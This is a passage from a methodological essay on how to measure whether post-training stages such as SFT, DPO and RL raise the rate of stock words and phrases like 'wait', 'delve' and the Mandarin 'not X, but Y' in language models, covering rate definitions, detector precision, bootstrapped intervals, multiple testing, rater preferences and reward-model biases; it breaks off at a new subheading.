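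A finding that a word is absent can be less sensitive to the set-up. Kou and colleagues measured the Qwen2.5-7B base model under three set-ups. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 13.2%, 48.2% and 61.6%, but its rate of "wait" stayed below 0.01 per 1,000 tokens in all three.

### A short protocol

1. **Fix the prompts.** Every checkpoint gets the same few hundred prompts, word for word. They should cover the kind of text in which people noticed the pattern, and preferably a second subject too.
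2. **Fix the settings within a series.** This includes the template, temperature, length limit, software and numerical precision. The limit should be high enough for nearly all responses to finish. For each checkpoint, record how many responses answered the question, hit the limit or looped, and give the rate for all responses and for finished ones.
3. **Sample with several random seeds.** A seed determines the program's random draws. Over six seeds at temperature 1.0, Kou and colleagues found a mean of 12.68 for the final OLMo 3 RL-Zero checkpoint, with a standard deviation of 1.55. For the base model these were 5.07 and 0.17. One run may be enough for the base model, but could easily be off by more than 10% for the RL checkpoint.
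4. **Repeat the comparison with a second prompt format.** Two or three checkpoints are enough, for example with half-documents if the main test used questions. If the word rises in both formats, the template probably didn't cause the increase. If it rises in only one, the claim should be limited to that format until fixed-text scoring or further prompts explain the difference.

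## Counting the pattern and judging whether it rose

Suppose a word occurs 100 times in one checkpoint's responses and 300 times in the next checkpoint's, with the same prompts and settings. The model may have come to favour the word, or its responses may have become three times as long. To tell these apart, a researcher can divide each count by the total number of words in the responses. The researcher also has to decide what counts as an occurrence and work out how much the result could vary by chance.

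### Rate, activation and length

Take $N$ responses, and let response $i$ have $\ell_i$ tokens and contain the pattern $c_i$ times. Three measures describe the sample:

$$R = 1000\,\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i \ell_i}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i > 0], \qquad B = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i > 0]}$$

$R$ is the rate per 1,000 tokens. $A$ is the activation, the share of responses that contain the pattern at least once (the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise). $B$ is the number of occurrences per activated response. The total count is $NAB$ and the total length is $N$ times the mean length $\bar\ell$, so

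$$R = 1000\,\frac{A\,B}{\bar\ell}$$

Peng and colleagues use the same identity with characters in place of tokens. The identity shows why a count per response can mislead. In the invented example below, the word has the same small chance of appearing at every position in both checkpoints, and only response length differs.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 400 | 1,200 |
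| Occurrences per response | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Activation | 63% | 95% |
| Occurrences per activated response | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Rate per 1,000 tokens | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Everything but the rate goes up, although the model is no fonder of the word than before.

This matters for studies that track activation during RL, which often changes the length of responses. In *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models*, Ma, Chern and colleagues (2025) trained vision language models on mathematics problems and recorded the share of responses containing any of 15 reflection words. This share correlated strongly with response length in all their experiments, and they suggest that reflection makes responses longer. But longer responses would also raise the share, even if the words' rate stayed the same. A rate per 1,000 tokens would help separate the two explanations.

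A word's rate and the length of the response often both change. Kou and colleagues compare the OLMo 3 base model's solution to one problem with the final RL-Zero checkpoint's solution. The base model wrote "wait" 10 times in 2,162 tokens, and the RL checkpoint wrote it 36 times in 2,764. The count rose by a factor of 3.6 and the rate by a factor of 2.8.

For patterns that can occur only once per response, activation is a better measure than the rate per 1,000 tokens. If a model ends every answer with an offer of further help and its answers grow from 200 to 400 tokens, the rate of such offers falls from 5 to 2.5 per 1,000 tokens, even though every answer still ends with one.

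Activation and rate can also rank models differently. The Mandarin "not X, but Y" appeared in 31.6% of the answers that Peng and colleagues collected from GPT and 23.5% of those from DeepSeek. But DeepSeek's rate was higher, at 2.97 uses per 10,000 characters against GPT's 2.54. This suggests DeepSeek repeated the pattern more often within an answer, wrote shorter answers, or both.

The unit of length also makes some difference. Tokens are convenient within a staged release, where the checkpoints normally share a vocabulary, but models from different families split text differently, so words or characters are safer for comparing them. Even within one release, Kou and colleagues found that "wait" had risen by 58% per token after 400 steps of RL-Zero but by 43% per sentence, which implies that sentences had become about a tenth shorter.

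### What the detector matches

A detector is the rule that decides what counts as an occurrence, usually a search pattern run over the text. The OLMo 3 RL-Zero run shows how much the result can depend on this rule. Over the run, the share of "wait" written with a following comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%. Multiplying the rate of "wait" at each end of the run by that share gives the rate with a comma, and the remainder is the rate without one.

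| Rate per 1,000 tokens | All forms | "Wait" with a comma | Other forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Final RL-Zero checkpoint | 12.4 | 4.7 | 7.7 |

RL hardly changed how often the comma form appeared but increased the other forms fourteenfold, so a researcher who searched for only some of the forms could misjudge RL's effect on the word.

Counting only the comma form can also exaggerate a rise. During the RL stage of the 7B Olmo 3 Think model, the overall rate rose from 3.9 to 4.5 and the comma share from 55.0% to 78.2%. The comma form therefore rose from about 2.1 to 3.5, or roughly 65%, while the word itself rose by about 15%. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at low reasoning effort, a search for the comma form would find almost nothing, although the model wrote "wait" 0.4 times per 1,000 tokens.

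Two properties of a detector determine how far its count is off. Precision, $p$, is the share of its matches that are real occurrences, and recall, $q$, is the share of real occurrences that it finds. If it returns $M$ matches, the true count is

$$\text{true count} = M\,\frac{p}{q}$$

A detector with mediocre precision and recall still gives the right ratio between two checkpoints if its precision and recall are the same at both. The comma search fails because its recall drops from 88.9% to 37.5% during the training whose effect it is supposed to measure.

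Kou and colleagues match every spelling variant of a word, which keeps recall stable. They search the decoded text rather than token IDs because a model's vocabulary may have separate tokens for "Wait", "wait" and the same word with a comma attached.

For ordinary vocabulary, a researcher usually wants to count "delve", "delves" and "delving" together. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) does this with software that reduces each word to its lemma, or dictionary form, and labels its part of speech. The label separates the noun "patient" from the adjective, and would also separate the noun "wait" from the verb. The software makes some mistakes. Juzek's English list contains the lemma "streamlin", which is missing its final letter, and "captivated", which should have been reduced to "captivate".

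Lists of reflection words produce another kind of false match. Ma and colleagues' list includes "yet" and "verify", but "yet" can simply mean "so far", and a problem may ask the model to verify something. Adding up the counts also hides differences between words. In the older of the two model generations they trained, "verify" spiked early and then fluctuated, while in the newer one "re-evaluate" and "re-examine" rose steadily. It is better to report each word's count as well as the total.

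Phrase templates are harder to detect than words. A search for "not", followed later by a comma and "but", will match "I have not checked, but it should work", which isn't a correction, and miss "This isn't a bug. It's a feature." For the Mandarin pattern, Peng and colleagues require a comma before the second half, limit the two slots to 160 and 220 characters, and don't let a match run past the end of a sentence. They note that their rule misses versions without a comma and sometimes matches questions.

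Every text in a comparison should go through the same detector. Peng and colleagues counted versions without a comma in their human reference but not in the models' answers. This probably makes the difference between models and people look smaller than it is.

Only reading the matches will show whether a detector works. Kou and colleagues found seven matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens from one model trained by zero-RL. The few genuine uses were all "But wait!" after the final answer, and the rest were inside garbled text. They also wrote a rule to detect when a model changed a value it had already stated. A language model checked 50 of the flagged passages and confirmed only 5. The rule had also missed all 19 changes in another set, so they discarded the rule's results.

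A reasonable routine is to read 50 matches from each checkpoint without knowing which checkpoint they came from, plus some unmatched text to look for misses. The researcher should then correct the rule and rerun it on every checkpoint. A spelling rule can't determine whether a genuine "wait" still introduces a reconsideration, which is a separate question.

### How far the count could vary by chance

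If occurrences were independent, the count would follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. Finding 100 occurrences in 50,000 tokens would give a rate of 2.0 per 1,000 tokens, with a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 2.4.

But occurrences cluster within answers. A model that has written "wait" once in a solution is likely to write it again, and it may write it many times on a hard problem. In the preference data for Tülu 3, Peng and colleagues found the Mandarin pattern 145 times in the preferred answers, 41 of them in a single answer.

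Suppose the 100 occurrences all come from ten responses with ten occurrences each. The variation between samples then comes mainly from the number of such responses, which has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. Each response contributes ten occurrences, so the total has a standard deviation of about 32, rather than 10. The interval for the rate becomes 0.8 to 3.2, more than three times as wide.

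In practice, the researcher can let the data show how strongly occurrences cluster by bootstrapping over prompts:

1. Draw prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some prompts will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all responses to the drawn prompts from both checkpoints, and compute the two rates and their difference.
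3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval for the change.

Resampling whole prompts keeps clustered occurrences together. Using the same draw for both checkpoints also removes much of the variation due to the prompts, because a prompt that elicits many instances of "wait" from one checkpoint often does so from the other. Kou and colleagues resample problems this way, 2,000 times for their curves.

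The choice of interval can affect the conclusion. In the 32B Olmo 3.1 Think model, the rate of "wait" was 4.52 before RL and 4.23 after it. Kou and colleagues' narrower intervals are about as wide as they would be if occurrences were independent. They run from 4.46 to 4.58 and from 4.17 to 4.29, so the word seems to have become rarer. When Kou and colleagues resample problems instead, the intervals extend about 0.3 on either side of each rate and overlap. This overlap doesn't rule out a real fall, because both checkpoints answered the same problems. An interval for the difference between the two rates would be a better test.

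### What a count of zero means

The square-root rule breaks down at zero, where it would give an interval with no width. If a phrase appears in a share $p$ of a model's responses, the chance of seeing it in none of $N$ responses is $(1-p)^N$. The largest share that would still produce an empty sample 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If the phrase appears in 0 of 199 responses, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 1.5%. It could still turn up in about one response in 67, often enough for regular users of a chatbot to notice.

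The same approximation works for tokens if occurrences are independent. Kou and colleagues found no "wait" in 424,454 tokens from the Qwen2.5-32B base model, which gives an upper limit of about 0.007 per 1,000 tokens.

Clustering can make such a limit far too low. A checkpoint might write "wait" 50 times in one response out of a hundred and never in the others. If each response is 1,000 tokens long, its true rate is 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. A sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no response with the word, in which case the token formula would give an upper limit of 0.03 per 1,000. It is safer to use the number of responses as $N$, or the number of prompts if each was sampled several times.

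To say that a stage introduced a word, a researcher needs a threshold for "absent", preferably one chosen before seeing the results. Kou and colleagues counted a zero-RL run as introducing "wait" only if the base model's rate was below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, the final model's rate was at least 0.05, and the final model's interval was entirely above the base model's.

### Rare words and long lists of words

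When researchers search a whole vocabulary for words that changed, as Juzek and Ward did with Llama, many words are too rare to give a stable ratio, and some of the thousands of comparisons will show large changes by chance.

The usual measure of change in such a search is the log ratio of the two frequencies, $\ln(R_2/R_1)$, which is undefined if either count is zero. Juzek deals with this in a comparison of human and machine text that would work equally well for two checkpoints. He gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its continuations with the real second halves. From each continuation he took a window of 12 tokens and recorded only whether a word occurred in it. If the word occurred in $c$ of $N$ windows, its smoothed prevalence and the log prevalence ratio (LPR) between model and human text are

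$$\ell(w) = \frac{c(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N + 1}, \qquad \text{LPR}(w) = \ln\frac{\ell_{\text{model}}(w)}{\ell_{\text{human}}(w)}$$

The fixed window removes the effect of response length, and a response stuck in a loop counts only once. Varying the window from 10 to 35 tokens barely changed the ranking of English words. But short windows would work poorly for a closing phrase because they would rarely reach it.

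The added half keeps the ratio finite, but the ranking of rare words depends on very little evidence. "Additionally" occurred in 421 of the model's windows and none of the human ones, so its LPR is 6.74 and it ranks first in the English list. "Emphasize" ranks second, with an LPR of 5.75, and occurred in 5,180 model windows and 16 human ones. If just one human window had contained "additionally", its LPR would have been 5.64 and "emphasize" would have ranked first.

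Juzek also set the LPR to zero for any word that appeared fewer than 20 times in the model's text. This suits a search for overused words, but would hide words that a training stage had suppressed. When comparing checkpoints, it makes more sense to set a minimum for the word's combined count in the two checkpoints.

Testing more words produces more chance findings. If a researcher tests 5,000 words at the 5% level and none has changed, about 250 will still appear significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here giving 0.00001. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5,000, the next with 0.05/4,999, and so on until one exceeds its threshold.

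Even after correction, the words at the top of the list tend to have inflated ratios, because chance helped put them there. A simple remedy is to find the words with half of the prompts and measure their ratios with the other half. A researcher who picked a word such as "delve" in advance, because readers had complained about it, doesn't need to correct for the size of the vocabulary.

When a sample is very large, a change can pass a significance test and still be small. Juzek tested whether the 20 most overused words in each language had become more or less common in news text between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. The change passed the corrected threshold in all 34 languages, although in eight of them the words had become rarer. The test treated each of the corpus's 7.1 billion tokens as independent, so even a small shift in which newspapers the corpus covered could produce a significant result.

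His comparison with control words is more informative. The overused words rose by 15.1% on average, while words that the model and people used about equally often fell by 4.5%. For checkpoints, a researcher could count "explore" and "examine" alongside "delve". If all three double after SFT, the model is probably writing more text that calls for such verbs, and the rise is weak evidence of a change specific to "delve".

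### Which stage added most depends on the scale

Suppose a word has the following rates per 1,000 tokens in a staged release.

| | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Increase over the previous checkpoint | | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Ratio to the previous checkpoint | | 5 | 4 |

DPO accounts for 1.5 of the total increase of 1.9, or 79%, but SFT multiplied the rate by five and DPO by only four. Which stage had the larger effect therefore depends on whether the increase is measured in absolute or relative terms.

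Differences show how many of the word's occurrences would be missing if its rate had stayed at the previous stage's level, so they suit someone who cares about the finished text. Ratios are closer to how training acts on a model. A language model computes a score for every token and turns the scores into probabilities. Adding a fixed amount to one token's score multiplies its probability by a nearly constant factor, as long as the probability is small. If the base model's rate were 0.1 and SFT and DPO each multiplied the rate by four, it would rise to 0.4 and then to 1.6. Measured by differences, DPO would account for 80% of the increase just because it came second.

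Ratios have a weakness too, because they depend heavily on the smallest count. If each rate in the table came from 50,000 tokens, the counts would be 5, 25 and 100. Even if occurrences were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 1.9 to 13 for the SFT ratio and from about 2.6 to 6.2 for the DPO ratio, so we couldn't tell which stage had the larger ratio. We could still tell that DPO added more occurrences, since the count rose by 20 at SFT and 75 at DPO, with margins of error of about 11 and 22.

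Peng and colleagues plot $\log_{10}(1 + I)$, where $I$ is the number of occurrences per 10,000 characters. Adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined when the count is zero, but it makes the result depend on the unit. When the rates in the table are per 1,000 tokens, DPO accounts for 69% of the increase on this scale. Per 10,000 tokens, the same rates become 1, 5 and 20, and DPO's share falls to 53%.

Shares of the increase don't make sense if one stage lowers the rate. With rates of 0.1 for the base model, 2.5 after SFT and 2.0 after DPO, SFT would account for 126% of the increase and DPO for −26%. The rates, with an interval for each change, are easier to interpret, and a reader can use them to calculate the changes on either scale.

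## Comparing base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models

Juzek and Ward had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the same 9,853 half-abstracts. They grouped words by dictionary form and part of speech, then used a chi-square test to find differences in frequency that chance would not easily explain. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model. The table shows some of the largest increases.

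| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced (adjective) | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,194% |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 3,124% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 1,598% |

The list of 814 words includes 28 of the 32 that earlier studies had named as typical of language models. The Instruct model used 813 of the 814 significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves of the abstracts, so post-training did more than correct a base model that used these words too rarely.

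### How firm the increases are

Many of the percentages depend on a single occurrence of a word in the base model's text. The base frequencies in the published top 20 are 0.6, 1.2, 2.4, 4.3 and 6.1 per million, all close to multiples of 0.61. A value of 0.6 therefore almost certainly represents one occurrence, and at least 14 of the 20 words have that value.

By the same reasoning, the Instruct model wrote "nuanced" about 90 times and the base model wrote it once. A second occurrence in the base model's text would have cut the increase from about 8,300% to 4,100%. If occurrences were independent, the 95% interval for the ratio between the two models would run from about 15 to over 3,000. For "underscore", with about 220 occurrences against 7, it would run from about 14 to 74. Both words clearly became much more common, but the data don't show which rose more, even though "nuanced" ranks first.

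Topical words can also get onto the list when counts are small. Juzek and Ward traced "radar" to a few abstracts about radar. The Instruct model kept to the subject in its continuations and the base model didn't. "Theanine", an amino acid found in tea, and "interoceptive" probably got onto the list the same way. Such words show that the Instruct model follows its prompt more closely, which is an effect of post-training but not a change in word preference. Counting how many different abstracts led to a word, as well as how often it occurred, would remove most of them.

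The part-of-speech tagger also added some noise. The verb "nuance" ranks second, with 39 occurrences per million, but many of these are probably the adjective "nuanced" mislabelled as a verb.

### The stages between Llama's two checkpoints

Meta turned the base model into the Instruct model using SFT, DPO, and training for tool use and safety, and any of these steps could have raised the count of "underscore". Juzek and Ward consider preference tuning the most plausible cause, arguing that none of the other steps is known to make a model overuse words.

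This is a weak argument, because few people had looked. SFT would also raise "underscore" if Meta's example answers used the word often. Meta hasn't published those answers, so outsiders can't check, but they could repeat the count on Tülu 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints. Juzek and Ward name OLMo as a good candidate for later work.

An earlier test by Juzek and Ward has the same limitation. They gave the base and Chat versions of Llama 2 a set of human abstracts and a set rewritten by ChatGPT-3.5, and measured per-word entropy, which is higher when a text is harder for the model to predict. The base model scored about the same on both sets, 1.62 for the human abstracts and 1.63 for ChatGPT's. The Chat model scored 1.05 and 0.89, so ChatGPT's abstracts were easier for it to predict. Llama 2's post-training had moved it toward ChatGPT's way of writing, but the two sets differ in much more than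 a few overused words. Meta had also again applied both SFT and RLHF, so the test can't separate their effects.

### What human raters preferred

If preference tuning is responsible, people who compare two answers should tend to prefer the one with more of these words. Juzek and Ward first tested this on abstracts with 201 participants in India and found no significant preference (p = 0.174). They had told ChatGPT-3.5 to add words such as "delves" and "surpasses" to the abstracts, which may have made the writing worse. Participants also tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they associated the word with AI.

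For the follow-up, Juzek and Ward generated many abstracts and selected those in which the words had turned up unprompted:

1. GPT-4o reduced each of 50 PubMed abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords.
2. Juzek and Ward kept abstracts of 90 to 110 words and discarded any that contained one of the 21 best-known overused words, including "delve". This left 8,710.
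3. They scored each abstract by adding up the increases of its words between the two Llama models.
4. For each set of keywords they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one, and used the 30 pairs with the largest gaps.

If $R_B(w)$ and $R_I(w)$ are a word's frequencies in the base and Instruct models, the score of a text is

$$S = \sum_{w} \frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{R_I(w)}{R_B(w)} - 1\right)$$

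where the sum runs over all the words in the text. The richer abstracts averaged 7.2 and the plainer ones 1.7.

Companies often hire people in Africa and Asia to rate answers, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines. They excluded 187, mostly for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the richer abstract 52.4% of the time.

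The 52.4% preference is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the stated significance (p < 0.01) suggests. The chi-square test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although they come from only 213 people and 30 pairs of abstracts. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, but its significance test compares this figure with zero, not 50%. The published numbers imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 49% to 55.5%. The result is in the predicted direction, but we can't rule out that people have no preference.

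The word "nuanced" complicates the result further. Because it occurs only once in the base model's text, it adds 8.3 points to an abstract's score, more than the average gap between the two abstracts in a pair. The selection therefore favoured pairs in which one abstract contained it. In those pairs, which must have been about eight of the 30, participants chose the richer abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the others. So these raters, if anything, disliked the word with the largest increase in Llama. Juzek and Ward suspect that people had come to recognise "nuanced" as an AI word, as had happened with "delve". They noticed the split only after seeing the data, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

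The experiment suggests a possible mechanism behind the word counts. If raters choose the text with more of these words even slightly more often, then across a large set of choices the words will be more common in the preferred texts. But nobody trained a model on these ratings to see whether its vocabulary changed. The paired abstracts may also have differed in other ways that raters liked, although Juzek and Ward found no clear pattern when they read them.

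### "Not X, but Y" in five model families

A separate SFT checkpoint lets researchers distinguish the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning. Peng and colleagues gave the same 1,061 Chinese prompts to 12 checkpoints from five model families, each with about 7 or 8 billion weights, and counted uses of the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). All five families have a base and an SFT checkpoint, and two also have a DPO checkpoint. The table shows the change in uses per 10,000 characters at each stage, measured on prompts that both checkpoints answered.

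| Family | Change from base to SFT | Change from SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | no DPO checkpoint |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| MiMo | +0.131 | no DPO checkpoint |
| InternLM2 | +0.165 | no DPO checkpoint |

All seven changes are increases. In absolute terms, DPO accounts for about nine tenths of Tülu 3's total rise and about three fifths of OLMo 2's. The results support Juzek and Ward's suspicion of preference tuning, though for a different pattern in a different language. They also count against the assumption that SFT plays no part.

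Some of the SFT increases are tiny. DeepSeekMath's is one extra use in about 650,000 characters, or one or two in the whole sample if its answers averaged 1,000 characters. Peng and colleagues give no intervals for these changes, so the increase across all five families is better evidence than any single figure. If SFT were as likely to lower the rate as to raise it, all five would rise by chance about 3% of the time.

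But that agreement depends on including answers that hit the length limit, as Peng and colleagues did. When they exclude these answers, OLMo 2's rate falls at SFT instead of rising. That leaves four increases out of five, and the probability of getting at least that many by chance rises to about 19%. MiMo's increase is also weak evidence of a general tendency, because much of its count comes from a few answers that repeat the construction many times.

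The prompts also changed at the SFT step, from a plain question-and-answer frame for the base models to the tuned models' own chat templates. Part of the increase at SFT could therefore come from the format, or from the models learning to answer at all. The DPO increases are easier to interpret because the SFT and DPO checkpoints both received chat templates. But these increases come from only two model families, and Peng and colleagues didn't include the RL checkpoints that follow DPO in both. RL might have raised the rate further or reduced it.

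### The gap between open checkpoints and commercial models

Most of these open checkpoints don't overuse the construction. On the tasks where Peng and colleagues had human texts for comparison, people used it 0.94 times per 10,000 Chinese characters. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints stayed below 0.5, and the highest reached 1.41. The five commercial models ranged from 2.38 to 8.68.

In the open checkpoints, SFT and DPO raise the rate, but mostly from almost nothing to somewhere below the human level. This doesn't explain how a model reaches several times the human level. The commercial models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, date from 2026, while the open checkpoints date from 2024 and 2025. The extra uses could come from stronger preference tuning, RL, training on text that earlier chatbots wrote, or something else that changed in between.

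The construction has an ordinary use in correcting a mistaken idea, so a high rate isn't a fault in itself. Peng and colleagues therefore also asked whether each use was needed. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is useful to someone who has just replaced the CPU without success. It is unneeded if nobody had suspected the CPU, or if the answer has already ruled it out. Of 307 uses by the commercial models, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled, 52.8% were correct but unneeded, compared with 11 of 33 uses by people. The boundary is hard to draw. Two people with a background in linguistics independently labelled 100 cases and agreed on the main category in 77.

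### Preferred answers

Peng and colleagues also searched the published DPO pairs of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 for the Mandarin construction. In Tülu 3's 271,958 pairs, 86 preferred answers and 75 rejected ones contained it, or 14.7% more preferred than rejected. In OLMo 2's 376,910 pairs, 253 preferred answers and 200 rejected ones did, or 26.5% more. The higher counts in preferred answers are consistent with the increases at DPO.

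The percentages are based on few answers. If the 161 answers in Tülu 3's data had fallen on either side at random, a difference of about 13 would be quite ordinary, and the actual difference is 11. OLMo 2's difference of 53 is harder to attribute to chance, since random variation would be about 21. The two datasets aren't independent evidence, because nearly all of Tülu 3's prompts also appear in OLMo 2's data.

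Preferred answers might contain the construction more often just because they are longer or contain more Chinese. After adjusting for both, Peng and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.95 for Tülu 3 (95% interval 0.67 to 1.33) and 1.04 for OLMo 2 (0.84 to 1.29), where 1 would mean that the construction is no more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. There is therefore little sign that answers were preferred for the construction itself. DPO could still have taught the models to use it, but even if the construction were clearly more common in preferred answers, that wouldn't prove that these preference pairs caused the increase.

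It is also unclear whether so few examples could matter. The construction appears in only about one in 3,200 preferred answers in Tülu 3's data and one in 1,500 in OLMo 2's. The models might have learned it from the English "not X, but Y" in the rest of the data and carried it over into Chinese. Peng and colleagues didn't count the English form, so this is only a possibility.

### Reward models and judges

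Reward models allow a more direct test of stylistic preference, because researchers can edit one sentence and see whether the score changes. Peng and colleagues took answers containing "not X, but Y", changed the sentence to "Y, not X", and scored both versions with five public reward models. The edit keeps the content the same.

Three of the five reward models (FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias) favoured the original order even where the correction wasn't needed, scoring it higher in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. ArmoRM weakly favoured the original order too, but InternLM2's reward model favoured the reversed order.

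An edited sentence may simply read worse than the one the model wrote. To check this, Peng and colleagues kept only the pairs in which a language model gave both versions the same scores for general quality. The table shows the results for these pairs.

| Reward model | Original scored higher | Reversed order scored higher | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 36 | 10 | 11 |
| Skywork | 30 | 11 | 26 |
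| OffsetBias | 38 | 14 | 5 |
| ArmoRM | 24 | 20 | 13 |
| InternLM2 | 16 | 28 | 23 |

The first three models still favour the construction after the check, so general quality, at least as the scoring model measured it, doesn't explain their preference. Training a language model against one of these three would probably make the construction more frequent, while training against InternLM2's reward model might make it less frequent. Peng and colleagues don't connect any of the five models to the training of the checkpoints in which they counted the construction. The scores show that rewards can favour the construction, but not that they did so when Tülu 3 or OLMo 2 was trained.

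Peng and colleagues also used two general language models as judges. Each compared the original answers with versions that kept only Y, on a scale where 1 is a strong preference for the original and 0.5 is a tie. Where nothing in the context had raised X, scores averaged 0.63 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.52 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither judge's scores were noticeably higher where the construction was needed. In one case, Claude described a sentence about Lionel Messi's World Cup win as slightly odd in its logic but preferred it because it read smoothly and passionately. A judge that scores this way would reward the construction whether or not the sentence has anything to correct.

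Peng and colleagues call their evidence from checkpoints and preference data observational. It shows that the construction becomes more common at later stages of training, but they would need to retrain models under controlled conditions to establish which stage or data caused the increase.

### English style before and after post-training

For English, several studies compare base models with finished assistants on features other than single words. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their tuned versions continue the openings of human texts such as news articles, essays and stories. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations and 98.5% of the tuned models'. GPTZero,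 another detector, flagged 2.9% and 84.5%.

These gaps are large, but part of them may come from the test, which gave the tuned models a chat template and the base models plain text. When Anand and colleagues gave both versions of three models the same plain-text prompts, the tuned version's detection rate was still higher, by 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 31 for Qwen2.5 7B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. Plain-text prompts also made the tuned models write worse, so these figures may understate their usual difference from the base models. Developers probably trained the detectors mainly on text from finished assistants, which would make base-model text harder to detect.

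A detector's verdict doesn't show which habits in the text led to it. Anand and colleagues also measured how much of each continuation matched passages in a large collection of text from before 2023. In all five kinds of writing, human texts overlapped most with the collection, base-model texts less and tuned-model texts least. Post-training therefore seems to make a model less likely to reproduce wording from earlier human writing. But they stress that their comparison can't separate the effects of training on example answers, preference tuning, safety training and the chat format.

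*Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) counts grammatical features and finds that instruction tuning moved Llama 3 further from human grammar and gave it features similar to GPT-4o's. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at two to five times the human rate, and nominalizations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives) at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports a similar contrast for Llama 3.1, using scores that each combine many linguistic features. The base model reproduced the human profile well, while many of the tuned model's texts had nearly the same scores regardless of the human originals, a loss of variety that a single average would not show.

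Some well-known figures for stock vocabulary compare models with human writers but don't include a base model. Carnegie Mellon University's *is it human or is it ai*, an article about the research on Llama 3 and GPT-4o, reports that ChatGPT used "camaraderie" and "tapestry" about 150 times as often as humans writing in the same genre. Llama models used "unease" 60 to 100 times as often as people. These ratios identify words worth tracing, but learning whether post-training was responsible would require counting the same words in the base model's output.

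### Em dashes and bold type

Post-training can also remove a habit people consider typical of AI. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B write essays on ten everyday topics. The base model used 4 em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000. The Instruct model used none in 9,241 words. Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, fell from 28 instances to 5.

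With only four em dashes, the base model's rate is uncertain, so we can't say how large the fall was. If the two models used em dashes equally often and independently, all four would still appear in the base model's text about 5% of the time. They might also come from a single essay. The Instruct model's low rate is much better established, because Freeburg found no em dashes in about 40,000 words from two Llama Instruct models in a separate test.

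Other finished models use em dashes often. Under the same kind of prompt, Freeburg counted 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words for GPT-4.1, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.0 for DeepSeek V3. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so even GPT-4.1's rate was within the human range. Freeburg proposes that all these models learn a tendency to use em dashes from Markdown text in pretraining, and that RLHF then strengthens it in some and suppresses it in others. The Llama comparison offers slight support for suppression but none for strengthening, because the test included no base version of a model that uses many em dashes. Freeburg also uses "RLHF" to mean all of post-training, so SFT could equally have caused the drop in Llama.

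*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compares SFT and DPO checkpoints from the OLMo family and finds about six times as many bold markers per response after DPO. The responses also became substantially longer, so the number of bold markers per 1,000 tokens rose by a smaller factor.

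## Testing whether the base model already had the preference

In Juzek and Ward's comparison, the Llama base model wrote "nuanced" about once and the Instruct model about 90 times. Post-training clearly raised the word's probability, but the counts don't show how likely the word was before. There are three possibilities:

- The base model gave the word a negligible probability in this kind of text, and later training introduced it.
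- The base model had a latent preference for the word. It seldom wrote it, but gave it a noticeable probability in the right places, or would have used it under a suitable prompt. Later training sharpened this preference.
- The base model already used the word freely. Later training changed its rate only moderately, or made the model write more of the text in which the word is common.

"Introduced" and "sharpened" differ by degree, because a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so no word is strictly absent. The distinction depends on whether the word's starting probability was high enough for a given kind of training to act on.

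### How far a reward can lift a word

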